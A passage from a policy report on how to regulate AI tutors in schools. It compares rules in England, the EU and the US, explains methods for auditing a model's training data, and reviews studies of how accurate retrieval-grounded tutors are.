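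In education, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside inspector, before putting the system on the market. The Act requires more about sources than the English standards do, but mostly as paperwork that the company writes about its own product. It doesn't require evidence that pupils learn.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other listed areas. Until then, a European school choosing a tutor cannot assume that the supplier has done any of this work.

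The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, also plans a legal instrument on AI in education. It could matter most in member countries that the AI Act doesn't govern directly, such as the UK.

### American proposals

ExcelinEd, an education policy group that drafts bills for state legislators, published a model law on AI in schools in February 2026. It calls for an assessment of a product's data sources and accuracy, and it requires continuing evaluation of the product's output. The review would include a product's sources, but they would not be the reason for holding it.

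The requirement for continuing evaluation could catch problems that arrive with a new base model, which a single approval would miss. The model law is much less help on learning, because ExcelinEd left the section on efficacy blank. A legislature that wanted evidence that tutors work would have to decide what evidence to accept. That would be hard at the moment because EdReports found so little outside evidence. A strict requirement would keep out nearly everything on sale, while a loose one would accept research on older products without the AI.

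American Compass, a conservative think tank, has proposed federal certification. Like the English scheme, this would replace many separate decisions with one. It would help small districts, which have nobody to test a tutor, but a mistake by the certifier would affect every state at once.

### Why scope follows use

| Rule | What brings a tutor into scope | Check on sources | Check on answers | Check on learning |
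|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's product safety standards | Being on offer for use in an educational setting; more duties if learners use it | None on the tutor's own training data or documents | Harmful content, hints before solutions, manipulation | Evidence for the company's own claims; a published impact plan |
| England's planned certification | Being an education technology or AI product | Outside its main focus | Safety | Outside its main focus |
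| UK Online Safety Act | Searching live websites, or letting users share content | Live search is itself one of the triggers | Illegal and harmful content | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | An intended purpose such as evaluating pupils' learning | Origin and quality of training data | Accuracy, which the provider states | None |
| New York City's moratorium | Use by pupils in elementary and middle school | None | None | None |

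In the table, only the Online Safety Act brings a tutor into scope because of a source, and only for live search. No rule in the table requires a bad test score before it applies. The common summary that scope depends on use by pupils fits England's learner-facing duties and New York's moratorium well. It fits the EU less well, because a tutor that pupils use every day can fall outside the high-risk category there, while admissions software that pupils never use falls inside it.

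There are practical reasons for this pattern. An official can usually find out from a product's website whether it is meant for pupils, but finding out what the base model was trained on takes records that the tutor company doesn't have. Test scores are no easier to use, because somebody has to test the tutor first, and a rule that starts from the score doesn't specify which tutors to test first.

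But defining scope by use puts a carefully built tutor in the same group as a carelessly built one, so a regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide where to send them. England's standards also cover only educational settings. Much of the AI that pupils use for schoolwork is general chatbots, often on their own phones and accounts, and a company that doesn't market its chatbot to schools or make it available for use in them has little reason to follow the standards.

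The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, wants the authorities to look at more than how the tools are used. Its priorities for education technology include a standard way to test whether tools work before they reach the market, and better oversight of the data they are trained on. It also wants to know how the effects on attainment differ between pupils from different backgrounds. None of the rules in the table would meet all of these priorities.

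### The call to pause England's AI tutoring programme

While working on safety rules, the department has also been commissioning AI tutors. It plans to develop them for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils by the end of 2027, to give children whose families can't afford private tuition similar support. In June 2026 it chose six UK companies as development partners, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

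That month, human tutors asked the department to consult them before any rollout and worried that the tools would lack human oversight (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). They have a commercial interest, but Eedi's trial gives some support to their concern about oversight. The AI tutor in the trial had a low error rate under supervision, which doesn't show that a program would be as accurate when talking to several hundred thousand children unsupervised.

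Campaigners went further in an *Open Letter* to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the education secretary, Lucy Powell, asking for a pause in the national rollout until the government has clarified the evidence. They rely mostly on findings that pupils do better while they have the AI and worse once they lose it, including a trial in which students who had used ChatGPT scored 17% lower after losing access than students who never had it. They also argue that an adult can often tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong or incomplete, but a child still learning the basics has less to check it against, and that this programme would start with children who are already behind.

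Some of the letter's objections would still apply if trials showed good results. The signatories fear that highly personalised teaching leaves pupils with less contact with each other and reduces the role of teachers. A tutor could raise every pupil's test scores and still have these effects, which no check on its sources or answers would detect.

The strongest reply to the letter is that pupils are already using AI, much of it worse suited to learning than a tutor that holds back the answer. Pausing the programme wouldn't stop a child from asking ChatGPT for the solution at home, and children without a private tutor would still have no AI tutor either. This argument depends on whether the new tutors would replace general chatbots or simply add to them, which nobody has shown. The signatories ask for a pause in the national rollout, so the department could agree and still run trials in a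 limited number of schools.

Ministers' public replies in November 2026 were mostly about safety. Paul Waugh, the minister responsible for AI in education, warned of an edtech "Wild West" and said the government was working on a code of practice, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026). The government's worries included products that use game-like features to keep children on screens longer. Two weeks later, Waugh answered a Conservative question about potential harm from chatbots by saying they should not be used in schools at all, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026).

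Waugh presumably meant general chatbots, since the department was preparing AI tutors for 450,000 pupils at the time. The distinction between chatbots and tutors is hard to write into a rule. The department's own standards put both under the same heading, and OpenAI turned its chatbot into a tutor with written instructions. Officials could distinguish them by behaviour, such as whether a product gives full solutions by default, but they would then need to test for it.

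The department is working on learning, the letter's main subject, outside the safety rules. In 2025 it invited companies to join an EdTech Impact Testbed Pilot, which would try out products in schools and colleges to see how they affect teaching and learning (Department for Education, *Expression of Interest*, 2025). Cumiskey's *Ministers plan to appoint edtech evidence checkers* describes a further plan for experts to help schools work out which products have the most impact, as part of a teacher training package worth up to £5 million. The experts' findings would be advice, so a school could still buy a certified tutor that none of them had looked at.

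## Establishing what a model was trained on

To use a trigger based on training data, a regulator would have to know which base model a tutor runs on, what text the developer trained it on, and whether any named body had chosen and checked that text. Developers' records and legally required disclosures can supply the last two facts. If neither is available, an auditor can test the finished model for traces of particular texts.

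How much evidence the regulator needs depends on what the company says. A developer that admits to using Common Crawl, as OpenAI does, has already said enough to trigger the rule. The hard case is a company that says its model learned only from approved material, as Pearson has said of the AI in its textbooks. Checking that claim would require a complete list of the sources and a way to find out whether the list left anything out.

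### Records kept with the data

The best-known form of record is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Whoever releases a dataset answers standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should not use it for, and who will maintain it. The maintenance question comes closest to what a source-based rule requires, because a source is controlled only if somebody can correct it.

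In practice, much simpler facts go missing. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning experts, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reported that popular hosting sites had licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A wrong licence doesn't make the content wrong, but if the sites can't reliably pass on a licence that the dataset's creator has usually stated somewhere, they are unlikely to hold a good record of who checked the maths.

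Research on the problem is still fairly new. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 95 publications on where language models' data comes from, based on a literature search that ended in March 2025. A trained model keeps no link to its training text, so if nobody recorded the sources at the time, they are very hard to reconstruct. Synthetic data makes this harder, because a model trained on text that another model wrote also depends indirectly on the older model's unknown sources. A full account of GPT-6 Astra's sources, for example, would have to cover those of the earlier OpenAI models that wrote some of its training text.

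### What the law makes developers publish

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, sorts the sources into public datasets, private datasets obtained from third parties, crawled web pages, user data and synthetic data. For crawled pages, developers must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they took from each, though small companies can give a shorter list. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the requirement began, so a tutor may be built on an older model that has no summary yet.

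Disclosure of training data is fairly detailed on paper, although OpenAI and Google describe the websites they crawled only by category. Even a full list of domains would show only that a forum was included, not which posts the model learned from or whether anyone had corrected the mistaken ones.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including:

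- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate number of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- when the developer collected it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law does not require a list of websites, but it applies further down the supply chain than the EU summary requirement usually would. It counts a company that substantially modifies a system as a developer, and fine-tuning can be a substantial modification. A tutor company that fine-tuned a rented model might have to provide its own summary, while one that only wrote a system prompt probably would not.

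Neither law requires developers to disclose whether anybody checked the material for accuracy. The EU template covers illegal content and how the developer respected copyright opt-outs, and California's law covers cleaning and processing. A regulator could use either summary to apply the trigger to a model whose developer admits to using web text. The summaries would be much less useful against a developer who falsely claims to have used only approved sources, because the developer writes the summary and no outsider has to compare it with the data before publication.

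### What a tutor company can find out

A regulator would usually start with the tutor company, which often knows little more than the public about what the model was trained on and may not share what it does know. In a small scan by EdReports, none of the makers of tutoring and writing tools clearly named the underlying model, and without that name a regulator can't look up the developer's summary of the training data.

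Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe AI development as a supply chain in which each organisation sees little of what the others do. They regard datasheets as snapshots of a single release that soon go out of date. They propose that every organisation in the chain keep a running log of each change and who approved it, in a form that is hard to alter unnoticed.

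A tutor company could already log the exact name and version of the base model, how it gets access to the model, the licence terms and any documents the developer supplied. It could also record every version of its system prompt, document store and fine-tuning data. If a pupil then got a bad explanation of common denominators, the company could work out which model and instructions were running that day.

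But the log would cover only the company's own work. For the base model, it would contain a name and a link to someone else's summary. The EU AI Act makes developers pass on documentation about the type and provenance of the training data, which helps a little. But this is still the developer's own account, and many open-source models are exempt.

### Testing whether a text was in the training set

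If the records are missing or the regulator doubts them, an auditor can try membership inference, a test of whether a model saw a particular text in training. It relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the text it learned from. The auditor feeds the model a passage and records the probability it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. A common summary is perplexity:

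perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Here L is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. The auditor treats low perplexity as evidence that the model was trained on the passage, and answers "yes" when it falls below a chosen cut-off.

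Some passages are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. Any competent model can easily predict "a half plus a third is five sixths", whether or not a particular web page containing it was in the training data. Many variants of the test try to correct for this. One, called Zlib, compares how hard the passage is for the model to predict with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. Another uses only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict.

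Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings, on models with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They attribute this partly to the size of the training data and the few times the model goes through it.

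A much more expensive test improves on this only somewhat. The auditor trains many reference models, some with the passage in their data and some without, to learn how each kind behaves. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, which fits the idea that repetition makes training data easier to detect. No regulator could afford to do this for a current model, and even the model's developer would struggle.

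The most recent tests had similar results. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so they could check every answer. The best methods, including Zlib, one of the simplest, reached an average AUC of 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other material, which might help with a maths tutor. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, looked at the later stages of training, where developers teach a model to follow instructions. They put a 7-billion-parameter model through those stages themselves, on more than 2.5 million examples, and the best of 13 methods reached 0.558.

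Earlier papers reported scores of around 0.8, mostly because of how they chose their passages. They compared old Wikipedia articles, which the model had probably seen, with articles written after its training ended. Anyone can tell that an article mentioning a 2023 hurricane is new without testing the model. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues matched the two groups for features such as vocabulary and, where they could, date and quality. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some methods shifted by up to 0.42. A regulator would face the same problem, since the texts an auditor can be sure a model never saw are usually newer than the ones in dispute.

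### Why a positive result is weak evidence

An average score can also hide the errors that matter most to a regulator. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should measure how many training texts a test catches while wrongly flagging at most about one in a thousand texts the model was not trained on. Most of the tests they examined did badly by that standard.

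*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can work out how often a membership test on a closed model gives a false alarm. To find that rate, an auditor would have to retrain the model without the disputed text and see how it behaves, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do so. A developer accused on the basis of a membership test can therefore always reply that its model just happens to predict that passage well.

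The same paper describes some tests that do work. A publisher could add a random nine-digit code to each chapter it puts online. If, for example, a model later ranks the real code among the 1,000 most predictable of the billion possible codes, the probability of that happening without training on the chapter is at most one in a million. The publisher could also watermark its text, or get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. The codes and watermarks only work for text marked before the developer collected it, so they can't show whether a fractions tutor learned from old, unmarked forum posts.

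Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, audit whole collections of documents. Their method scores each document in pieces, compares the scores with those of documents known to be outside the training set, and produces a list of suspects in which the expected share of false accusations stays below a chosen limit. A regulator would want evidence in roughly this form. However, the guarantee depends on the comparison documents being of the same kind as the suspect ones, and the auditor also needs the model's token probabilities and a few documents whose status is already known. If the developer has to supply these, the regulator is again relying on the developer's cooperation.

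Many of the tests fail when the training text has been reworded. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that detection got much worse when a developer paraphrased the text before training on it, although the model still learned the content. They also note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 American copyright case over books used in training, the judge relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. Court-ordered records have so far established more about training data than tests on the models have.

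Repetition also makes it harder to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training set may overlap heavily with text inside it. For example, thousands of pages explain how to add a half and a third in nearly the same words, and it hardly matters to a pupil which of them the model saw.

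All of these tests check for texts that the auditor already has. They might catch a company that denied using a particular textbook, but they can't confirm that a model learned only from approved books, because the auditor would have to test for every other text.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

In training data attribution, an auditor takes something the model has said, such as a wrong rule for adding fractions, and looks for the training text behind it. In the strict sense described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), this means estimating how the answer would change if the developer removed a training example or gave it a different weight. The classic technique, influence functions, estimates that effect from how each example changed the model's internal numbers during training.

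The calculation is too large to run directly on a modern language model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that approximations needing less computation have been used on models with 70 billion parameters. It is unclear whether they justify the effort, since plain keyword search does better on some benchmarks and worse on others.

A looser version of the question is simply which documents support the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this with 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, so a model could only have learned the facts from those articles. They trained nine models on the articles, asked questions about the contents, and used several methods to rank the articles by how likely each was to be the source. Their best method placed a correct source in its top ten 77.2% of the time for plainly worded questions and 17.7% of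 the time for indirect ones. Across all five styles of question it averaged 52.2%, against 37.3% for the best standard text search.

Pupils often ask indirect questions, such as "Why isn't it 2/5?", which has few words in common with a page on common denominators. The search also covered a few thousand articles, while a current model learns from trillions of tokens. Most importantly, the method needs the collection of candidate documents, which developers of closed models don't share. Attribution might let a developer's own staff, or an inspector working in its offices, find the forum thread behind a recurring mistake. But the researchers warn that a document's high ranking doesn't prove that it caused the answer.

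Some newer methods solve part of this problem. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer tags each training dataset and trains the model to report the tag when a question contains a special marker. With five datasets, two models reported the correct tag about 96% of the time, and they were similarly accurate when the researchers reworded the questions. Ordinary users never see the tags, but a tutor company with access to them could find out whether a bad explanation came from, say, its licensed textbooks or its chat logs.

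The developer has to add the tags during training, so the method cannot be applied to models already in use. Nobody has shown that it scales to the millions of overlapping sources in a web crawl. It also relies on the developer's honesty, since a dishonest developer could train a model to name a respectable source for everything.

An auditor can use distribution fingerprints without the developer's help. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*. They draw a large sample of a model's output and measure how closely its vocabulary and meaning match a reference set from the data's owner. A model fine-tuned on one clinic's patient conversations keeps some of that clinic's habits of speech, even if the developer paraphrased the conversations first. The method identified 95.62% of the models that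 had used the data and wrongly flagged 4.38% of those that hadn't, averaged over the range of cut-offs where its performance was stable.

Those figures are far better than anything in membership inference, but the task is easier because the test covers fine-tuning on one sizeable, distinctive collection, and the owner has to supply the reference set. Eedi might use it to find out whether a rival had fine-tuned a model on Eedi's question bank, but it would not reveal what a base model had learned from the web. False alarms would also add up in a wide search: if a regulator screened 100 tutors and five had used the collection, the test would flag about five that had used it and four that had not.

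These methods all work best on fine-tuning data or on data that somebody prepared for the purpose. A tutor company that did its own fine-tuning could simply document that data, but neither the company nor an outside tester can establish what web text the base model was trained on.

### Models with open training data

A few developers avoid this problem by publishing their training data. Many models described as open are only open-weight, which means anybody can download the finished model but not the text it was trained on. PeteChat's Llama model is one of these, so the university that runs it can't inspect its training data. Of the open models that Shi and colleagues considered for their benchmark, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 had released the data for every stage of training.

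A regulator can inspect OLMo 2's training data directly. It includes filtered web pages, academic papers, computer code, Wikipedia, web pages containing mathematics, posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and a set of curated maths problems. Shi and colleagues indexed this data with a tool that searches for exact sequences of words, and used it to check whether 13-token stretches of a passage appeared there. A regulator could search the same way for the incorrect sum "1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5", read the documents where it appeared, and see whether anyone had corrected it.

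An inspector who did so would find plenty of uncontrolled text. The developers filtered web pages by an automatic quality score. For the Stack Exchange posts in the final data, they kept questions with at least three votes and answers with at least five. Votes from strangers are some evidence that an answer is right, but they are not a check by a named body. A training-data trigger would therefore require review of a tutor built on OLMo 2, just as it would for one built on GPT-6 Astra.

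A tutor company might escape the rule if the regulator had to prove that its sources were uncontrolled and the model's developer had published nothing about them. Drafters could prevent this by presuming that undisclosed training data is uncontrolled. But open models like OLMo 2 would also trigger the rule, so it would give developers no reason to publish their data unless openness brought some benefit, such as a shorter review.

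## Whether approved reference material makes a tutor's answers correct

A regulator can read a tutor's reference documents, unlike its training data. Approving those documents does not guarantee correct replies, because several steps come between the document and the reply, and each can introduce a mistake.

### How a passage reaches the pupil

Before any pupil asks a question, the tutor company prepares its documents for retrieval by splitting them into passages, often a few paragraphs or one section of a chapter. Short passages match questions more precisely but may separate a rule from the worked example that explains it, while long ones bring in irrelevant text.

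A second, smaller model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a pupil types a question, the software converts the question in the same way and compares it with the passages, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's list and d is the passage's. The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line adjusts for the size of the numbers, so the highest possible score is 1. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose for simplicity that the question about 1/2 + 1/3 becomes (3, 4), a passage on common denominators becomes (4, 3), and a passage on measuring flour becomes (5, 0). The passages score 24/25 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.6, so the software picks the one on common denominators. The score reflects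 how alike two texts are, so a false passage can score as highly as a true one.

The software then adds the best passage or passages to the prompt and instructs the model to use them. The passages influence the model's reply, but so does its training, and the model can still depart from what the passages say.

### Where errors enter

| What goes wrong | Example with 1/2 + 1/3 | Would reading the documents reveal it? |
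|---|---|---|
| The document is wrong | The answer key gives 2/5 | Yes |
| The software picks the wrong passage | The tutor explains how to multiply fractions | No |
| The store has no suitable passage | The book covers only fractions with the same denominator | Yes, if the inspector checks what is missing |
| The model ignores the passage | The tutor uses decimals and rounds the answer to 0.8 | No |
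| The model misreads the passage | The tutor turns 1/3 into 3/6 instead of 2/6 | No |
| The model fills a gap from its training | The book gives a rule without a reason, and the tutor supplies a bad reason | No |

Retrieving the wrong passage is a particular risk with children, who often type very little. Eedi avoided this in its trial by using the pupil's wrong answer to look up the misconception instead of searching.

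When the approved material has no suitable passage, the tutor can decline to answer, which keeps it within that material but leaves the pupil stuck, or it can answer from what the base model learned in training. The company makes this choice in the tutor's instructions, so a regulator who reads only the documents won't find out which option it chose.

### A textbook and 51 questions

*Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering* (Levonian, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how often the search for source material goes wrong with real students' questions. The researchers worked with the developers of Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp used mainly by low-income pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. They took 51 questions that students had posted on an online maths platform, such as "How do I multiply fractions". For each one, the software fetched a section from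 their only source, a free pre-algebra textbook published by OpenStax. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

Three of the researchers rated how relevant each section was. About 71% of the sections the model received from a good textbook were at least on the right topic, and only a third were partly relevant or better. These figures are rough because the researchers deliberately chose a book that wouldn't cover every question, and the three raters often disagreed. A tutor with several books and a newer search model would probably do better.

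The researchers then compared three prompts. One had no textbook section, one included the section with a note to use it only if relevant, and the strictest included it with an instruction to refer to it in the reply. Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the replies without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They liked the replies written with the optional section best. They ranked the strictest prompt no higher than the one without a textbook section, although they could tell that its replies were closer to the book.

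The raters did not find the most popular replies noticeably closer to the textbook than those written without it, and the relevance of the textbook section didn't predict which replies they preferred. The textbook may have helped other than by supplying content, such as by showing the model how to set out an explanation, but the study doesn't settle this.

Levonian and colleagues also tried an extreme prompt, telling the model to repeat the student's question and then copy out the most relevant paragraph. These replies scored highest on automatic measures of closeness to the source, but they did not adapt the paragraph to the student. The researchers therefore separate groundedness, meaning that the reply can be found in the document, from faithfulness, meaning that it also answers the question. A regulator who rewarded groundedness alone would favour a tutor that only copies from the textbook.

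A regulator can't learn from the study how many replies were wrong, because the raters were adults who ranked replies by preference. The study also compared a textbook with no textbook, whereas a retrieval trigger depends on the difference between a controlled store and an uncontrolled one. To measure that difference, researchers would have to give one model the same questions with an approved textbook, with open web search and with neither, then have teachers mark the replies without knowing which setup produced each one. The web would probably cover more questions, and the textbook would probably match the methods taught in class more often. It is harder to guess which would produce fewer errors, especially now that base models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

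### England's 67% and 92%

English ministers have quoted a much more impressive result. In August 2024 the government announced a £3 million "content store" of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil work for AI companies to use. Its press release, *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech*, said that giving models this kind of data could raise accuracy to 92%, from 67% with "no targeted data". Cumiskey reported the same comparison in *£3m government AI ‘content store’ to help teachers plan lessons*. The tests measured something much narrower than how often chatbots answer pupils' questions correctly.

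The AI company Faculty described tests it ran for the Department for Education in a technical report, *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024). Faculty had built a prototype to help teachers mark writing by eight- and nine-year-olds. The tool combined LanguageTool, an ordinary proofreading program, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Faculty tested it on 47 sentences, each with a single spelling, punctuation or grammar mistake. To score a point, the tool had to locate the mistake exactly and match it to the right item in the national curriculum.

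| Date | Published accuracy | Sentences right, out of 47 | What Faculty had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 33% | 12 | Starting version: LanguageTool finds the mistakes |
| 8 January 2024 | 67% | 30 | GPT-4 looks for mistakes that LanguageTool missed |
| 18 January 2024 | 85% | 38 | Better hand-written rules for sorting and locating mistakes |
| 26 January 2024 | 92% | 43 | Fuller curriculum definitions with examples, and better locating |

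The published percentages are slightly higher than the counts give at most stages (30 out of 47 is 64%). A larger problem is that "no targeted data" doesn't describe the 67% version, which already sorted mistakes into curriculum categories. Eight of the 13 sentences gained after that came with better rules, such as checking a corrected prefix against the list of prefixes pupils should know. The other five came with fuller definitions and a better way of locating mistakes. Curriculum material contributed, since the rules and definitions drew on it, but all four versions had some of it, so the table can't show how much difference it made.

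When Faculty replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in the finished tool and kept the same curriculum material, accuracy fell from 92% to 63%. This is a larger difference than the one the government attributed to data.

The 47 sentences were also an easy test. Faculty had GPT write them to contain mistakes from the same coded list that the tool used, and its developers used the sentences to improve the tool while building it. They also tested the finished tool on 11 pupils' essays with known mistakes inserted, and it missed 41% of those mistakes.

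Faculty's developers tried putting the whole curriculum text into the prompt, but the models usually couldn't match a mistake to a requirement, and the matches they did make were almost always wrong or inconsistent. The developers also tried retrieval, which was cheaper, but the passages it fetched were often irrelevant because the search matched the essay's subject rather than its mistakes. In one test essay, a story about a child creeping downstairs to the fridge, the pupil wrote "dore" for "door". The relevant curriculum rule covers common words with unusual spellings, so its text is nothing like the story's.

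So the developers rewrote selected curriculum requirements as structured entries, each with a type of error, a school year, a short description, and right and wrong examples. The structured version worked, and it cost about a seventh as much as supplying the full text. This is the report's most useful result for designing a source rule, because a regulator who asked only whether the document was approved would have treated both versions alike, even though the prose version was nearly useless. A procurement document on the government's Contracts Finder site describes the finding more accurately than the press release did, as evidence that "codified content" can improve how AI models perform in education.

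### The content store since 2024

Faculty later reported another gain from the content store, at a one-afternoon event it ran in June 2025 for teams to improve prototypes they had built earlier that year. O'Garro-Priddie (2025), who works for Faculty, wrote in *Innovating EdTech with AI* that the winning team's tool for marking GCSE English (the exam that English pupils take at 16) was 32% more accurate with content store data. O'Garro-Priddie did not state the starting accuracy, the number of scripts or whether the 32% meant percentage points. The result is promising, but it does not replicate the 2024 tests.

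The store is now open to any developer as a public test version. According to the Department for Education's *Licensing* page, it holds material from the department, the schools inspectorate Ofsted, the national testing agency and the Education Endowment Foundation, as well as lessons from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free teaching resources. The department is also building a machine-readable version of the national curriculum (the plan is described in *AI Classroom Tutors*), which fits what Faculty learned about prose and structured data.

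All the figures so far concern marking, which is work for teachers, so the 92% should not be applied to a program that talks to pupils. The Department for Education separates the two to some extent. Its support scheme for companies using the store excludes projects involving AI tutors or pupil-facing chatbots (*Advanced Support Programme*, 2026). The reason may be administrative, since tutors have their own programme, and a tutor company can still use the store without joining the scheme.

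Oak's experience also suggests that approved content isn't enough. Its lesson-planning assistant, Aila, retrieves from Oak's own lesson library, a tightly controlled source. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, Oak still built a second AI tool to check the accuracy and quality of what Aila produces.

### A statistics exam with the answers supplied

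The cleanest way to test what approved material can do is to give the model the right document every time, so that it doesn't have to search. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports a test close to this in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich. In January 2024, 70 students took a mock exam of 38 tasks on a platform called StudyLabs. For each task, the platform sent GPT-4 the question, the instructor's correct solution, the marking guidelines and the student's answer, and GPT-4 wrote feedback.

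A member of the research team who also grades the real exam read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a colleague checked the ones marked as faulty. They found at least one error in 167 of them, or 7%. The count included anything that might confuse a first-semester student, so some of the errors are small. But nobody else checked the feedback that the first reader had passed, so there may be more errors.

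About 11% of the feedback on students' wrong answers contained an error, compared with about 3% of the feedback on right ones. Students who have made a mistake need the explanation most and are least able to spot an error in it.

Two mistakes made up 64 of the 167 cases. In 34 of them, students had to read quartiles from a table introduced one question earlier, but GPT-4 used data from the start of the set and gave the wrong values. In the other 30, GPT-4 misread the variable "children in the household", which the exam defined as yes or no, and explained the result as if the variable counted children.

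Fourteen pieces of feedback mixed the supplied solution with material from GPT-4's training. There are two valid ways to calculate chi-squared, a measure of how strongly two characteristics are related. The instructor's solution used the shorter formula. GPT-4 showed that formula but explained the longer method, so the explanation didn't match the formula students saw. An inspector who had read the solution would have found nothing wrong with it.

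The instructor's solution contributed to another 10 errors. Students had to interpret a figure of 0.3021 euros. Some correctly wrote 0.3021 euros, and GPT-4 marked them wrong because the instructor had written "30 cents". A human marker would know that these are the same amount after rounding. Approved material written for human readers can omit this kind of detail, and a human reviewer is unlikely to notice the omission.

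Other faults included misleading explanations of ordinal data (categories with an order, such as school grades) and a few inventions, such as feedback that mentioned birds and fish on a question about owning cats and dogs. The researchers worry more about fluent explanations that are subtly wrong than about mistakes like these, which a student can see. Students may well have missed the subtle errors. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of those who had taken the mock exam called the feedback useful.

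GPT-4 also gave different feedback on equally good answers. Several students correctly identified the measures of central tendency, which are kinds of average. Some learned only that they were right, while others also learned why the remaining option didn't belong. Using the same document for the whole class didn't give every student the same explanation, as a textbook page would have.

OpenAI released this version of GPT-4 in June 2023, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, particularly the misread variable, so 7% is a poor estimate of how often a current tutor errs. But the mistakes show that a model can have the correct answer in its prompt and still explain it wrongly, so somebody has to check the replies.

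### What a retrieval trigger would catch and miss

A trigger based on retrieval would catch a tutor that searches the open web, or one whose store mixes lecture slides with unchecked forum answers. It would also give companies a reason to know what is in their stores. With a controlled source, somebody is responsible for fixing a faulty answer key. That is easier than correcting a base model, and the fix reaches every pupil whose question brings up the key.

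The trigger would miss the Munich tutor. The instructor wrote and checked the solutions and could change them, so the source was fully controlled. All 167 faulty pieces of feedback would have reached students without setting off a review. The trigger would also miss a tutor whose search regularly fetches the wrong chapter of an approved book.

A rule based on sources would also flag some tutors that answer correctly. If the drafters close the study-mode loophole, a tutor without a document store counts as uncontrolled, yet a current base model may rarely need a textbook for common topics such as adding fractions. In the study by Levonian and colleagues, raters ranked replies written without the book as highly as replies the prompt had tied closely to it. The rankings measured preference rather than accuracy, but they give little reason to think the tutor without a document store needed more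 scrutiny.

A badly written rule could also make tutors worse. If a company could escape review by keeping its tutor strictly within approved text, it might instruct the model to quote the book or to refuse any question the book doesn't cover. Quoting the book resembles the strict prompt that raters liked less. Refusing every question that lacked an at least partly relevant section would have left most of the 51 maths questions unanswered. Rules that require a controlled store should therefore specify what a tutor may do when the store has no answer, and perhaps require it to tell the pupil that it is no longer working from the approved material.

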